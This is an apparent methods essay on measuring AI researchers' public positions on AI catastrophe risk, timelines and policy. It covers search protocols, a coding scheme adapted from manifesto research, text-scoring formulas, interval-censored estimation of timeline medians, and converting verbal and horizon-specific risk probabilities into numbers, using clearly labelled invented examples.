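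Politics can change who appears on a list from one year to the next. In March 2026 NeurIPS published a rule that appeared to exclude researchers at Chinese organisations on a US sanctions list. It reversed the rule four days after the problem came to light and apologised for what it called a miscommunication with its lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology had ended funding for travel to that year's conference and announced that applicants for its grants could no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements (*Statement*, 2026). The Wire China (2026) reports that the fallout continued after the reversal. A list drawn from NeurIPS 2026 alone might therefore have fewer Chinese authors than one from 2025, for reasons unrelated to who does AI research. In its own study of NeurIPS authors, MacroPolo (2019) warned that a single conference gives an incomplete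 picture of a country's talent. Pooling several conferences over two or three years reduces the problem.

Including Chinese researchers in the sample is of little use if the search covers only English websites, because people who have written only in Chinese will be recorded as silent. More than half of the DeepSeek researchers whom the Hoover Institution traced had never held an affiliation outside China, and they may have no reason to post in English. The search has to use each person's name in Chinese characters and cover platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Zhihu, and someone who reads Chinese has to code the texts. The same applies to researchers who write in French, Japanese or Korean. A team that can't do this should limit its population to researchers who write in English and say so in the title.

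### Searching for each person

Everyone in the sample should get the same search. Without a fixed time limit, a searcher who has heard that someone is worried about AI will keep looking until they find a quotation that confirms it, but will give up quickly on an unknown doctoral student. A workable rule is 40 minutes per person, divided in advance among the same places in the same order: personal website, employer's blog, social media accounts, recorded talks and podcasts, forums, and a general web search. For 1,000 people, that takes about 670 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person.

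The search terms should be the same for every researcher and should include words that sceptics use. "Existential risk" and "p(doom)" are mostly the vocabulary of people who take the idea seriously. One respondent to O'Donovan and colleagues wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and mentioned HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A search for "existential risk" would miss this clear statement of position. The list should also include "superintelligence", "science fiction", "hype" and "doomer".

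Searchers should log every search, including those that find nothing. A few lines of such a log, with invented entries, might look like this:

| Researcher | Place searched | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | Personal website | 5 | Nothing on AI risk |
| 412 | Social media | 15 | Two posts, saved |
| 413 | Personal website | 5 | No website |
| 413 | Talks and podcasts | 10 | One talk, on another subject |
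| 414 | General web search | 10 | Four people with this name, can't tell them apart |

Researcher 413 will count as silent if the searcher also finds nothing in the remaining places. Researcher 414 should not count as silent, because the searcher never found the right person. Surveys have a similar problem, since people who never receive an invitation can't refuse it. Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 92% of their names, and 8% of those addresses failed.

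Even the 413 people with no results may have made statements outside the places searched. A 40-minute search would miss a remark made 50 minutes into a podcast. To estimate how often this happens, a second person can spend several hours searching for statements by each of 50 people drawn at random from this group. If ten of the 50 turn out to have made one, about a fifth of the whole group has been wrongly counted as silent.

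The study also needs a date window, whose length should depend on how fast opinion is changing. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months it moved to 2047. Combining statements from 2016 and 2022 would therefore have had little effect on an estimate of researchers' timelines, but combining those from 2022 and 2023 would have obscured a large change. A short window avoids this problem but captures statements from fewer researchers. Two years is a sensible compromise at present, provided that the team also reports the most recent six months separately. The team should fix the closing date before it starts. For example, closing the window in September 2026 instead of August would add the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation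 from Anthropic.

### Which texts to use

When searchers find a researcher quoted in a newspaper, they should look for the original source, because reporters shorten quotations and may drop a condition such as "if we do nothing". If the only source is an interview with the newspaper, the direct quotation can stay in the dataset, marked as second-hand. Paraphrases should be left out because the reporter chose the words.

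Searchers should check transcripts against the recording, but only for the few minutes around the relevant passage. Automatic transcripts confuse "fifteen" with "fifty" and lose the end of "can't", and either mistake can completely change a code. Searchers should also save a copy of everything, along with the thread or question that prompted it. Brooks and Dupuis, who used an AI model to extract claims from social media posts, found that some posts meant the opposite of what the model inferred, for instance because the writer was joking.

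A repost without comment does not count as a statement, since people share things they disagree with. If the researcher added a comment, only the comment counts.

Co-authored pieces are more difficult. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article published in Science in 2024, has 25 authors, among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Each put their name to it, but it is unlikely that all 25 would have chosen the same words. One option is to use a co-authored text only when a person has no statement of their own, and to mark it so that others can rerun the analysis without it. (Signed letters are harder still, as most signatories had no part in writing them.)

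When a researcher changes their mind, the dataset should keep every dated statement, and the latest clear one in the window should count as their position. If it didn't have to be clear, a throwaway post from last week could replace a long essay from last year.

Finally, each person should have one position in the final count, however much they have written, but coders still need a cap on how much they read from prolific writers. Brooks and Dupuis took up to 1,000 of the most recent posts from each of about 740 accounts, going back no further than March 2023, and ended up with 400,000 posts. Half the accounts had fewer than 480. Because this cap keeps only the most recent posts, it covers a shorter period for people who post a lot. Somebody who posts ten times a day reaches 1,000 in just over three months, while an occasional poster's texts may go back more than two years. It is better to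 take the latest relevant statement plus a random selection of, say, nine others from the whole period.

### Publishing codes about named people

Including names lets readers check a dataset, but it also attaches labels to people who never agreed to take part. Brooks and Dupuis published a leaderboard of accounts, with a rough p(doom) and a rough timeline that an AI model had supplied for each. Some of those people may never have given a number, and readers will probably assume that a number next to a person's name came from that person.

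A fair rule is to publish a named code only where the person has stated the position explicitly, and to send it to them first so they can correct it. The passage and its date should appear beside the code. Inferred positions should appear only in totals. People who haven't stated a position should also be counted only in totals, since "no statement on extinction risk" beside a name can look like an accusation. It also makes sense to treat the head of a laboratory differently from a student who posted once. Removing the student's name doesn't make them anonymous if the file includes the post, because anyone can paste the text into a search engine. Other researchers can get the full file on request if they agree to keep it private.

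The details collected to group people may be more sensitive than their opinions. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* used software to classify whether authors' names were Chinese in origin. That is defensible for statistics about thousands of papers, but it would be unpleasant to find such a label in a public file about oneself. Sheehan and Zhuang mention a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government. Their article gives totals for the 100 people they traced and names only one, Yang Zhilin, the founder of the AI company Moonshot. In the European Union, data protection law covers public posts and gives special protection to political opinions, so a team should get an ethics review and legal advice before it starts collecting.

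### An invented study of 1,000 researchers

Suppose that a team follows these rules and draws 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are laboratory staff and 800 are academics. It searches for all of them and finds a codable statement about AI risk for 200. Coders judge 120 of those 200 to be concerned. (All these numbers are invented, and later sections will use them again.)

The naive estimate is that 120/200, or 60%, of AI researchers are concerned. Its standard error, which measures how much the figure would typically vary from one random draw to another, comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

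√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a report might give the result as 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 67%. This interval covers only sampling error among researchers who state a view. It doesn't account for coding mistakes, for people who write something other than what they believe, or for the 800 who wrote nothing codable. If the team drew 4,000 researchers and again found statements for a fifth of them, the standard error would fall to about 1.7 points, but any difference between those who state a view and those who don't would bias the estimate as much as before.

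## Writing the coding rules with the methods of manifesto research

After searchers save each researcher's texts, coders need written rules for working out positions from them. Political scientists have worked on the same problem since 1979, when the Manifesto Research Group began to collect and code election programmes. Its successor, the Manifesto Project, has rules for dividing texts and settling doubtful cases that also work well for AI researchers' writings. The project's best-known score works much less well for them, because it counts how much a party writes about an issue as part of the party's position.

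### How the Manifesto Project codes a text

A coder first divides the manifesto into quasi-sentences, each making one claim. Volkens (2002), in *Manifesto Coding Instructions*, counts "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces" as two quasi-sentences. Promises to ban chemical weapons, refuse cruise missiles and negotiate the removal of nuclear bases count as three, although all concern disarmament. A long passage that makes a single argument counts as one. Coders skip tables, section headings and introductions by party leaders.

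The coder then gives each quasi-sentence one code from a fixed list. According to *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026), the current handbook, which Annika Werner and colleagues revised in 2021, has 56 main categories in seven domains, such as Economy and External Relations. Code 000 is for text that fits none of the categories. Category names have changed between editions. For example, category 503 was "Social Justice" in 2002 and is now "Equality: Positive". Anyone who borrows the scheme should therefore record which edition they used.

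Finally, the project converts the counts into shares of the whole text. Its *manifestoR* software (Lewandowski, Merz and Regel, 2025) leaves out headings first. Analysts calculate the project's left-right score, known as Rile, by adding the shares of 13 categories associated with the right and subtracting the shares of 13 associated with the left.

Coding by quasi-sentence can break an argument into very small pieces. In 1983 the British alliance of Liberals and Social Democrats called unemployment a scandal and listed its effects in a single sentence. Volkens's model answer splits that sentence into seven quasi-sentences in six categories, including Labour Groups, Social Harmony and Law and Order. These codes show what the alliance connected with unemployment, but they divide its view of unemployment itself among several categories.

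Volkens's rules for doubtful cases are probably more useful to a study of AI researchers than the categories are:

- When two categories fit, the more specific policy usually wins. "We want more social security for workers" goes under welfare, not under labour groups.
- A linking sentence such as "we envisage several measures" takes the code of the sentences around it.
- Coders read the whole paragraph before they code its first quasi-sentence. Halterman and Keith, in *Codebook LLMs* (2024), found some quasi-sentences impossible to code without the one before.
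- Coders record what a statement says and do not guess where it might lead.
- Coders write down every decision that the handbook does not settle, so that they can decide the next similar case in the same way.

### Emphasis and position

The project's founders designed the scheme around *saliency theory*, the idea that parties differ mainly in which issues they stress. Budge and colleagues wrote that "all party programmes endorse the same position, with only minor exceptions" (quoted in Lowe, Benoit and colleagues, 2011, *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*). No party campaigns for more crime, for example, so a party that expects voters to trust it on crime will talk about crime a lot, while its rivals will talk about something else. If this is right, counting how often a party raises an issue is a good way to measure where it stands.

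The theory explains why many categories cover only one side of an issue. *Additive manifesto decomposition* (2023) points out that the scheme has one category for favourable statements about the military and another for unfavourable ones, but only one for peace, because no party is against peace.

Lowe and colleagues object that stressing an issue is different from taking a position on it. The scheme itself has more than a dozen pairs of opposed categories, on issues such as trade protection and European integration. These pairs would be unnecessary if all parties agreed on those issues. Parties can also oppose a popular cause indirectly. In 1988 the Danish Liberal Party wrote that environmental policy should not leave Danish companies worse off than their foreign competitors. Lowe and colleagues read this as a preference for industry over the environment, but the scheme has no category for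 opposing environmental protection.

Later editions of the handbook have filled some of these gaps. Version 5 has subcategories for negative statements about democracy, law and order, and agriculture. But the project's main dataset counts these statements as uncoded text to stay comparable with older data that lacked the subcategories, according to the project's codebook as quoted in *From Measurement Instruments to Data* (2024). Including both sides of a question from the start is much easier than adding one later.

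Some of the debate about AI fits saliency theory. Hardly anyone opposes making AI safe, so a category called "AI safety: positive" would include nearly every researcher who mentioned the subject. The head of an AI company who wrote "safety rules must not let foreign companies overtake ours" would be doing much the same as the Danish Liberals.

The likelihood of extinction is different, because researchers openly disagree about it. Suppose two researchers each write an essay of 100 quasi-sentences. The first argues in 40 of them that extinction from AI is science fiction. The second writes mostly about a technical problem, but states in five that AI will probably kill everyone. A count of mentions would make the first researcher look eight times as worried as the second. Thomas Dietterich's argument against asking about extinction would also count as a mention of it.

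Emphasis is still worth measuring, as long as it isn't mistaken for position. O'Donovan and colleagues measured emphasis when they asked about researchers' greatest worry, while Grace and colleagues measured position when they asked about the probability of extremely bad outcomes. A study that counts quasi-sentences can separate emphasis from position by asking coders what each quasi-sentence is about and then, separately, which side it takes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reproduces instructions for the first step from a 2016 study, whose coders chose between economic policy, social policy and neither. In a similar task described in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), crowd workers labelled sentences about social policy as liberal or conservative.

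### Three ways to score an essay

Suppose an essay has 200 quasi-sentences, with 30 in favor of caution about advanced AI, 10 against it and 160 about something else. There are three common ways to turn such counts into a score.

The *all-text score* is the difference between the two sides divided by the length of the whole text:

(30 − 10) / 200 = 0.10

The *relevant-text score* divides the same difference by the number of quasi-sentences that take a side:

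(30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.50

The *log score*, which Lowe and colleagues proposed, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, after adding 0.5 to each:

ln(30.5 / 10.5) ≈ 1.07

Suppose the author cuts the 160 quasi-sentences about other subjects and publishes the remaining 40 as a post. The argument about caution is the same, but the all-text score rises from 0.10 to 0.50. The other two scores do not change. The table adds two texts that never argue against caution.

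| Invented text | For caution | Against | Total | All-text | Relevant-text | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 30 | 10 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Post cut from the essay | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Short one-sided post | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Long one-sided essay | 150 | 0 | 200 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 5.71 |

Rile, an all-text score, has the same problem with manifestos. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a manifesto with 200 sentences, 100 of them right-wing and none left-wing, which scores 50 on a scale from −100 to 100. If the party adds 50 sentences that are neither, the score falls to 40, as though the party had moved to the left. An all-text score is a particularly poor choice for AI researchers, because some write long essays on many subjects and others write short posts on one.

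The relevant-text score, which Kim and Fording proposed in 2002, solves this problem. But a text whose relevant sentences all take the same side gets the maximum score, whether it has five such sentences or 500.

Lowe and colleagues justify the log score by how readers notice changes in a party's position. If a manifesto had 50 sentences in favour of European integration and 20 against, readers would hardly notice one more against. If it had 10 in favour and 4 against, one more might look like a change of policy. Research on perception supports this idea, since the smallest change in loudness that people notice is roughly proportional to how loud the sound already is. Adding 0.5 to each side makes scores from small counts more stable and avoids taking the logarithm of zero. When Lowe and colleagues compared the scores with independent expert surveys of party positions, they concluded that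 the log score was a far better predictor than the older scores.

They also provide a way to estimate the uncertainty. For the invented essay, the standard error is

√(1/30.5 + 1/10.5) ≈ 0.36

which gives a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 1.77. In other words, the essay is consistent with an underlying balance of anywhere from 1.4 to 5.9 cautious quasi-sentences for each opposing one. The approximation needs about ten relevant quasi-sentences, so it is unsuitable for most social media posts. It also leaves out coding mistakes.

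Emphasis gets a separate score, the logarithm of the share of the text that is about the issue at all, with 1 added to the numerator. The essay scores ln(41/200) ≈ −1.58 and the post ln(41/40) ≈ 0.02. The difference between them belongs in this score, because the post is almost entirely about caution and the essay is not.

The log score is the best of the three for comparing balanced texts of different lengths, but among people who only argue for one side, it mostly measures how much they write. The long one-sided essay in the table scores almost three times as high as the short post, although both writers may hold the same view. This is a serious weakness when scoring AI researchers, but it probably matters less for parties, which publish a full programme before each election. Benoit, Laver and colleagues (2012), in *How to scale coded text units without bias*, warn that coding other documents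 as if they were manifestos causes serious error in the usual left-right estimates. They recommend the log score as an immediate improvement, but even with it, a short post is less informative than a long essay.

All three scores also require someone to decide which statements belong on which side, such as whether support for publishing a model's weights is an argument against caution. Däubler and Benoit (2022), in *Scaling hand-coded political texts to learn more about left-right policy content*, use a statistical model that estimates how categories relate to left and right with few assumptions made in advance, but this would need many coded texts. The scores also don't show how likely a writer thinks a risk is. Someone who writes three cautious sentences for each opposing one might put the risk of extinction at 2% or at 80%. Researchers also often set out objections at length to answer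 them, so the ten opposing quasi-sentences in the essay might not reflect the author's own view.

For most studies of AI researchers, it is therefore better for coders to read each statement as a whole and answer a few questions about it. Manifesto research also has a precedent for this in the *European Parliament election study 1979-2019, Euromanifesto study*, where coders placed each manifesto as a whole on several scales, such as environmental protection versus economic growth, as well as coding its contents by topic.

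### A model codebook

The codebook has to define its terms, because coders will otherwise use their own definitions. Halterman and Keith use protests to show how much definitions can differ. One dataset, on political violence in Pakistan, excludes all non-violent protests, while another, on elections, counts resignations and complaints by elites as protests. *Populism* (2017), a coding guide adapted from the Manifesto Project's, handles a disputed term by giving coders some reading on the dispute and then a single definition to apply.

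In the codebook below, "catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The timeline is for AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people.

| Question | Answer | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of catastrophe | Serious | The writer calls it likely, or a real or significant risk |
| | Remote | The writer calls it very unlikely, impossible or a fantasy |
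| Timeline | Within ten years | Counted from the date of the statement |
| | Later | More than ten years after the statement |
| | Never | The writer does not think AI will reach this level |
| Urgency | Now | The writer treats the danger of catastrophe as pressing today |
| | Not now | The writer thinks it can wait or needs no attention |
| Preferred policy | Stop | Pause or end the development of more powerful AI |
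| | Restrict | Binding rules that could slow or limit development |
| | Continue | No rules that would slow development, or faster progress |
| All four questions | No position | The text does not answer the question, or the writer doesn't know |
| | Mixed | The writer gives conflicting answers and does not choose between them |

If a statement includes a date or a probability, the coder also copies it word for word, including any conditions, so that someone can convert it to a number later. If the writer refers to "AGI" or "human-level AI" without defining the term, the coder answers the timeline question and adds the note "level undefined".

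The four questions are separate because the answers often don't go together. Yann LeCun's view that even a remote risk calls for precautions, for example, has no good place on a single scale from sceptic to believer. Coders must also not guess the answer to one question from the answer to another. In *Political Parties*, an older codebook, Janda similarly warns that references to central control of the economy don't show that a party wants the government to own industry. Likewise, a researcher might want to pause AI development because of unemployment. Someone who signed the July 2026 letter for an international framework that could slow frontier AI would get "restrict" for policy and "no position" for likelihood, unless they had written something else.

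"No position" is different from finding no statement. Janda's *Variable Coding and Data Quality* has separate codes for a question that nobody coded, a question that does not apply to a party, a file with no information, and a file whose sources disagree in a way the coder can't resolve. A study of AI researchers should likewise distinguish people the searchers couldn't identify, people with no relevant texts, people whose texts leave a question unanswered, and people who contradict themselves. If all four are coded "unclear", no one can separate them afterwards.

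### Borderline cases

Coders learn more from difficult examples than from definitions. The statements in this table are invented. A question not listed in the second column gets "no position".

| Statement | Codes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could wipe us out." | None | "Could" is compatible with a chance of 0.1% or 50%. |
| "Talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today." | Urgency: not now | The writer objects to the attention and does not estimate the risk. |
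| "Human-level AI will be here by 2030, so safety research can't wait." | Timeline: within ten years, level undefined. Urgency: now | People who favour any of the three policies can support safety research. |
| "If companies carry on like this, we will lose control for good." | Likelihood: serious | The condition describes what the writer thinks is happening already. |
| "Extinction is very unlikely, but we should stop until we know more." | Likelihood: remote. Policy: stop | Each question gets its own answer. |
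| "Safety rules must not let foreign companies overtake ours." | Policy: continue | The writer opposes rules that would slow development. |
| "Many of my colleagues think AI will end humanity." | None | The writer reports a view without adopting it. |

Volkens's model answers treat reported views in a similar way. The 1983 Alliance manifesto described the Labour Party's plans as "massive further nationalisation". Volkens codes that sentence as criticism of a rival's competence, not as nationalisation.

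Some of these choices are debatable. A team might count "AI could wipe us out" as "serious", reasoning that people rarely mention a risk they think is tiny. That would probably raise the share of researchers counted as worried considerably. The stricter rule is safer because it doesn't require coders to guess, but the team should mark these statements so that it can report the result both ways.

The rules also settle how to code a post by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, which two coders could have read differently. He gets "no position" for likelihood, because he declined to give an estimate and his phrase "go poorly" is vaguer than the codebook's definition of catastrophe. He gets "now" for urgency, because he called the current pace terrifying.

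For every code except "no position", the coder should copy the passage that supports it into the dataset. This makes mistakes easy to find, and coders who can't find a passage will realise that they were guessing. Before the main coding starts, the team should try the codebook on about 50 texts from people outside the sample, revise it and then stop changing it. Only a supervisor should be able to add a category. Volkens warns that coders tend to create too many. Coders had made more than 80 subcategories for countries in transition to democracy, and the project merged 30 of them back into the main categories because they were almost empty.

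### One code per person

Many researchers will have several statements in the study's date window, and they may not agree with each other. The following steps produce one code for each person, question and period:

1. Set aside every statement with "no position" on the question. If none is left, the person's code is "no position".
2. Use statements in the person's own words if there are any. Otherwise use co-authored texts and signed letters, and mark the code accordingly.
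3. Take the code of the latest remaining statement.
4. If another remaining statement from the 90 days before it has a different code, enter "mixed", unless the person explains that they have changed their mind.

Here is an invented researcher whose statements all fall within a two-year window ending in August 2026:

| Date | Text | Likelihood | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Essay | Serious | Restrict |
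| 12 November 2025 | Signed letter | No position | Stop |
| 20 May 2026 | Talk | Remote | No position |
| 6 July 2026 | Post | Serious | No position |

The likelihood code is "mixed", because the talk and the post are only 47 days apart and disagree. Without the post, it would be "remote", since the talk is more than a year newer than the essay. The policy code is "restrict", because the essay, unlike the letter, is in the researcher's own words. That code may be wrong if the researcher's views on policy became stricter during 2025, but anyone with all four rows can apply a different rule.

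The 90-day limit is arbitrary, so a team should fix its limit in advance, repeat the calculation with 30 and 180 days, and report whether the shares change much. It should also report the "mixed" group separately. In Vael Gates's interviews, adding that group to one side was enough to decide the majority on alignment.

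## Turning statements about dates and probabilities into numbers

Coders following the codebook copy each date or probability word for word, so a team must turn those words into numbers before it can compare researchers. For timelines, the natural choice is a person's *median date*, the year by which they give AI a 50% chance of having arrived. The blogger jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Shane Legg putting a 50% chance on AGI "in the next 3 years", so his median was 2028. Most statements are less explicit and only place the median before or after some year.

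In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years", which literally means by 2023. But he saw that the phrase was ambiguous and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His own upper limit was seven years later than the literal one. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same dates. If he had repeated the original phrase, a coder counting from 2010 would have had to move the limit to 2040. When a writer clarifies a phrase like this, coders should use the clarification.

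### One date or two limits

Armstrong and Sotala gave every prediction a single "median" date. If the person had attached a 50% chance to a year, Armstrong used that year. If the person had given a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. "Within thirty years" could be a range, which puts the date 15 years away, or a deadline, which puts it 30 years away, so Armstrong read extracts from the papers to decide which was meant.

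AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each statement:

- The *minimum probable year* (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist.
- The *maximum improbable year* (maxIY) is the latest year by which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist.

"AI will not be here by 2080" has a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY, while "AI will arrive in about 2045" has 2045 for both. The table shows how the same rules apply to some real predictions. The first two come from AI Impacts summaries of a book and an article, and the rest come from jessicata's list.

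| Prediction | maxIY | minPY |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil: a singularity around 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Paul Allen: no singularity by 2045 | 2045 | None |
| Andrew Critch, 2025: 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | None | 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, 2025: 30% chance of fully automated remote work in ten years | 2035 | None |
| Ilya Sutskever, 2025: "five to twenty" years until AI learns as well as a person | 2030 | 2045 |

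Kurzweil and Allen disagreed, but a dataset with one column for the date would show 2045 for both. A probability other than 50% still limits the median, as Critch's and Erdil's rows show. Someone who gives 75% by 2028 has a median no later than 2028, and someone who gives 30% by 2035 has a median after 2035.

Across the whole MIRI dataset, the choice of reading changes the median date by a few years and the mean by more than twenty:

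| Reading | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's dates, original data | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's dates, cleaned data | 2030 | 2046 |
| minPY | 2037 | 2067 |
| maxIY | 2033 | 2067 |

AI Impacts calls its means fairly meaningless because a few extreme predictions, such as one of AI in 3012, dominate them. The four years between the median maxIY and the median minPY are not a typical person's range, because many statements supply only one of the two dates.

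According to AI Impacts, both methods can mislead. Armstrong's method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably mean much the same thing. The AI Impacts method turns "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" into a minPY of 3000, and readers who see only that number may forget that the speaker probably expected AI much sooner.

These dates also depend on which year an interviewer asks about. Someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 will say yes if asked whether there will be AI in 2060, and their minPY will be 2060. A chart of minPY dates therefore shows the latest that people's medians could be, and the medians are probably earlier. The maxIY has the opposite problem, since someone who says "not by 2040" could have a median of 2041 or 2200. So coders should note who chose the year.

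Even "about 2045" is ambiguous. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* notes that people who predict a date without a probability may mean the year by which they think AI is 50% likely to arrive, or the single most likely year. The most likely year can be much earlier if they also think AI might take a very long time.

### Estimating a distribution from intervals

The two dates form an interval that contains the person's median. If one is missing, the interval is open at that end. Medical statisticians often have data like this. A dentist who examines a child once a year knows only that a tooth came through between two visits. Gómez, Calle and colleagues (2009), in *Tutorial on methods for interval-censored data and their implementation in R*, use that example to explain how to estimate a distribution from such intervals. They note that many researchers simplify the problem by using midpoints,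 but a statement like "not by 2040" gives an interval with no upper end, and so no midpoint.

The standard method is an algorithm that Turnbull published in 1976. It divides time into periods at the dates that people mention, then finds the share of people in each period that makes the observed statements most probable. Here are 30 invented researchers who all use the same definition of AI:

| Invented statement | Researchers | Median by 2030 | 2031–2040 | After 2040 |
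|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By 2030" | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "By 2040" | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| "About 2035" | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| "Not by 2030" | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| "Not by 2040" | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Share | | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The eight people who said "by 2040" could belong in either of the first two periods. The algorithm starts with a guess, such as a third of all researchers in each period, and splits the eight in proportion to it, so four go in each. It splits the seven who said "not by 2030" in the same way. Adding up the columns gives 10, 12.5 and 7.5 people, which is a better guess than the first. The algorithm then splits the eight and the seven again in the new proportions, and repeats this until the totals stop changing, at 9, 15 and 6.

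In symbols, each step replaces the share w_j of period j with

w_j ← (1/n) × Σ_i [ a_ij w_j / Σ_k a_ik w_k ]

where n is the number of researchers and a_ij is 1 if researcher i's statement allows period j and 0 if it does not. Free software does the calculation, including an R package that Belzile, in *Nonparametric maximum likelihood estimation for survival data*, describes.

A team that used only the year in each statement would instead put 13 of the 30 researchers at 2030, including the seven who had said "not by 2030", and nobody after 2040.

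The estimate describes how researchers' medians are spread out, so 30% by 2030 means that an estimated 30% of researchers have a median of 2030 or earlier, not that researchers give AI a 30% chance of arriving by then. The estimate can't show where in a period the medians lie, and it can be uneven when there are few statements. In an example with six overlapping intervals, Gómez and colleagues get a third of the total in each of three short periods and nothing in the two periods between them.

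A more serious problem is that the method assumes an interval shows only that a person's median lies within it. This is reasonable if an interviewer asks everyone about 2040, but doubtful when people choose the year themselves. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, discusses a forecast of "at least 1.5 degrees" of warming. Listeners expect a figure close to 1.5, because a forecaster expecting a much larger one would have said so. Similarly, a researcher who volunteers "by 2040" probably doesn't have a median of 2028.

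Repeating the estimate with narrower intervals for volunteered statements can show how much this matters. If "by 2040" and "not by 2030" both mean a median between 2031 and 2040, the share of researchers in the example with a median by 2030 falls from 30% to 20%, the share between 2031 and 2040 rises from 50% to 67%, and the share after 2040 falls from 20% to 13%. The typical researcher's median is between 2031 and 2040 in both versions. A study should report both.

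### Words for risk

Many researchers describe risk in words such as "likely" or "remote". Official bodies have assigned numerical meanings to such words, but they don't agree on them. Teigen reports that "very unlikely" means 0–10% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It means 5–20% in the US intelligence guidelines that *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested on 924 people.

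Ordinary readers differ even more. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier studies into a table of average values for 115 expressions. Using the table to convert each researcher's words into numbers could mislead, because an average can hide disagreement between readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites an average of about 37% for "possible", although people tend to read the word as either close to zero or close to 50%. The 19 language models tested in that paper gave an average of about 51%, so having a model do the conversion wouldn't solve the problem.

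The meaning of a word also depends on what people are talking about. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described triggering an avalanche, and one took it to mean 8%. This may be because even a 10% chance of an avalanche seems high to them. Extinction is worse than an avalanche, so a researcher who writes of a "high risk" of it might well mean 5%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average, so "rare" and "high risk" could describe the same probability.

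It is therefore best to leave verbal statements as categories unless the researcher has said what number they mean by a word. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person uses these words fairly consistently, even though different people use them differently. If a researcher once explained that by "significant risk" they mean about 20%, a coder can reasonably apply that figure where they use the phrase in other statements from the same period.

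Evan Hubinger and Neel Nanda each gave a probability of "at least 10%", which should be recorded as an interval from 10% to 100%. By Teigen's reasoning, their real figures are probably not far above 10%, though someone who wants to avoid an argument over the exact number might choose a low minimum that nobody will dispute. A team can avoid guessing by reporting the share of researchers who give at least 10%, as Grace and colleagues did in their survey. Both men count towards that share, but we can't tell from their statements whether they would also count towards the share who give at least 20%. To estimate a full distribution, a team can use Turnbull's method on probabilities just as it does on dates.

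### Different horizons

Probabilities of catastrophe often cover different periods, and a 10% risk over ten years is much more alarming than a 10% risk over a century. The usual conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the risk over ten years is 10%, the chance of getting through them is 0.9. The chance of getting through three such decades is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the risk over thirty years is about 27%. It is less than 30% because a catastrophe in the first decade leaves nothing for the later ones to destroy. In general,

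risk over T years = 1 − (1 − risk over t years)^(T/t)

With T = 1 and t = 10, this gives a yearly risk of about 1.05%.

Aird (2020) used this conversion in a database of existential risk estimates, turning the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of 30% over five centuries into 6.89% per century. But Leslie wrote that the chance of survival was "perhaps as high as 70 percent", which makes 30% a minimum. The database lists the original estimate as "at or above 30%", but the converted figure is not marked as a minimum.

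For AI, the assumption of constant risk is often wrong because many people think the danger depends on when advanced AI arrives. In jessicata's list, David Krueger predicted in 2025 that "real AI" was about five years away and would lead to human extinction, probably within a few years of its development. That means little risk at first and then a great deal. Someone else might expect AI within ten years, give a 10% chance that it kills everyone soon afterwards, and think the danger will then be over. Their figure for thirty years would still be about 10%, but the formula would give 27%. A third person, who expects AI in twenty years, might give 1% for the next ten years and 25% for the next thirty. The formula would turn their 1% into 3% for thirty years.

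The formula can fail even for people who believe the risk is constant, if they don't know how large it is. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20% per decade. They would give a probability of 10% for ten years and about 24% for thirty.

A safer conversion doesn't assume constant risk. The chance that something happens within thirty years can't be smaller than the chance that it happens within ten, so "10% in ten years" means at least 10% in thirty, and "10% this century" means at most 10% in thirty. These limits are wide, but they are correct whatever the person thinks about timing. If a team also publishes figures that assume constant risk, it should label them clearly. The best solution is to have people spread their probability over time themselves, as *Forecasting thread existential risk* invited its readers to do, but few existing texts include such a breakdown.

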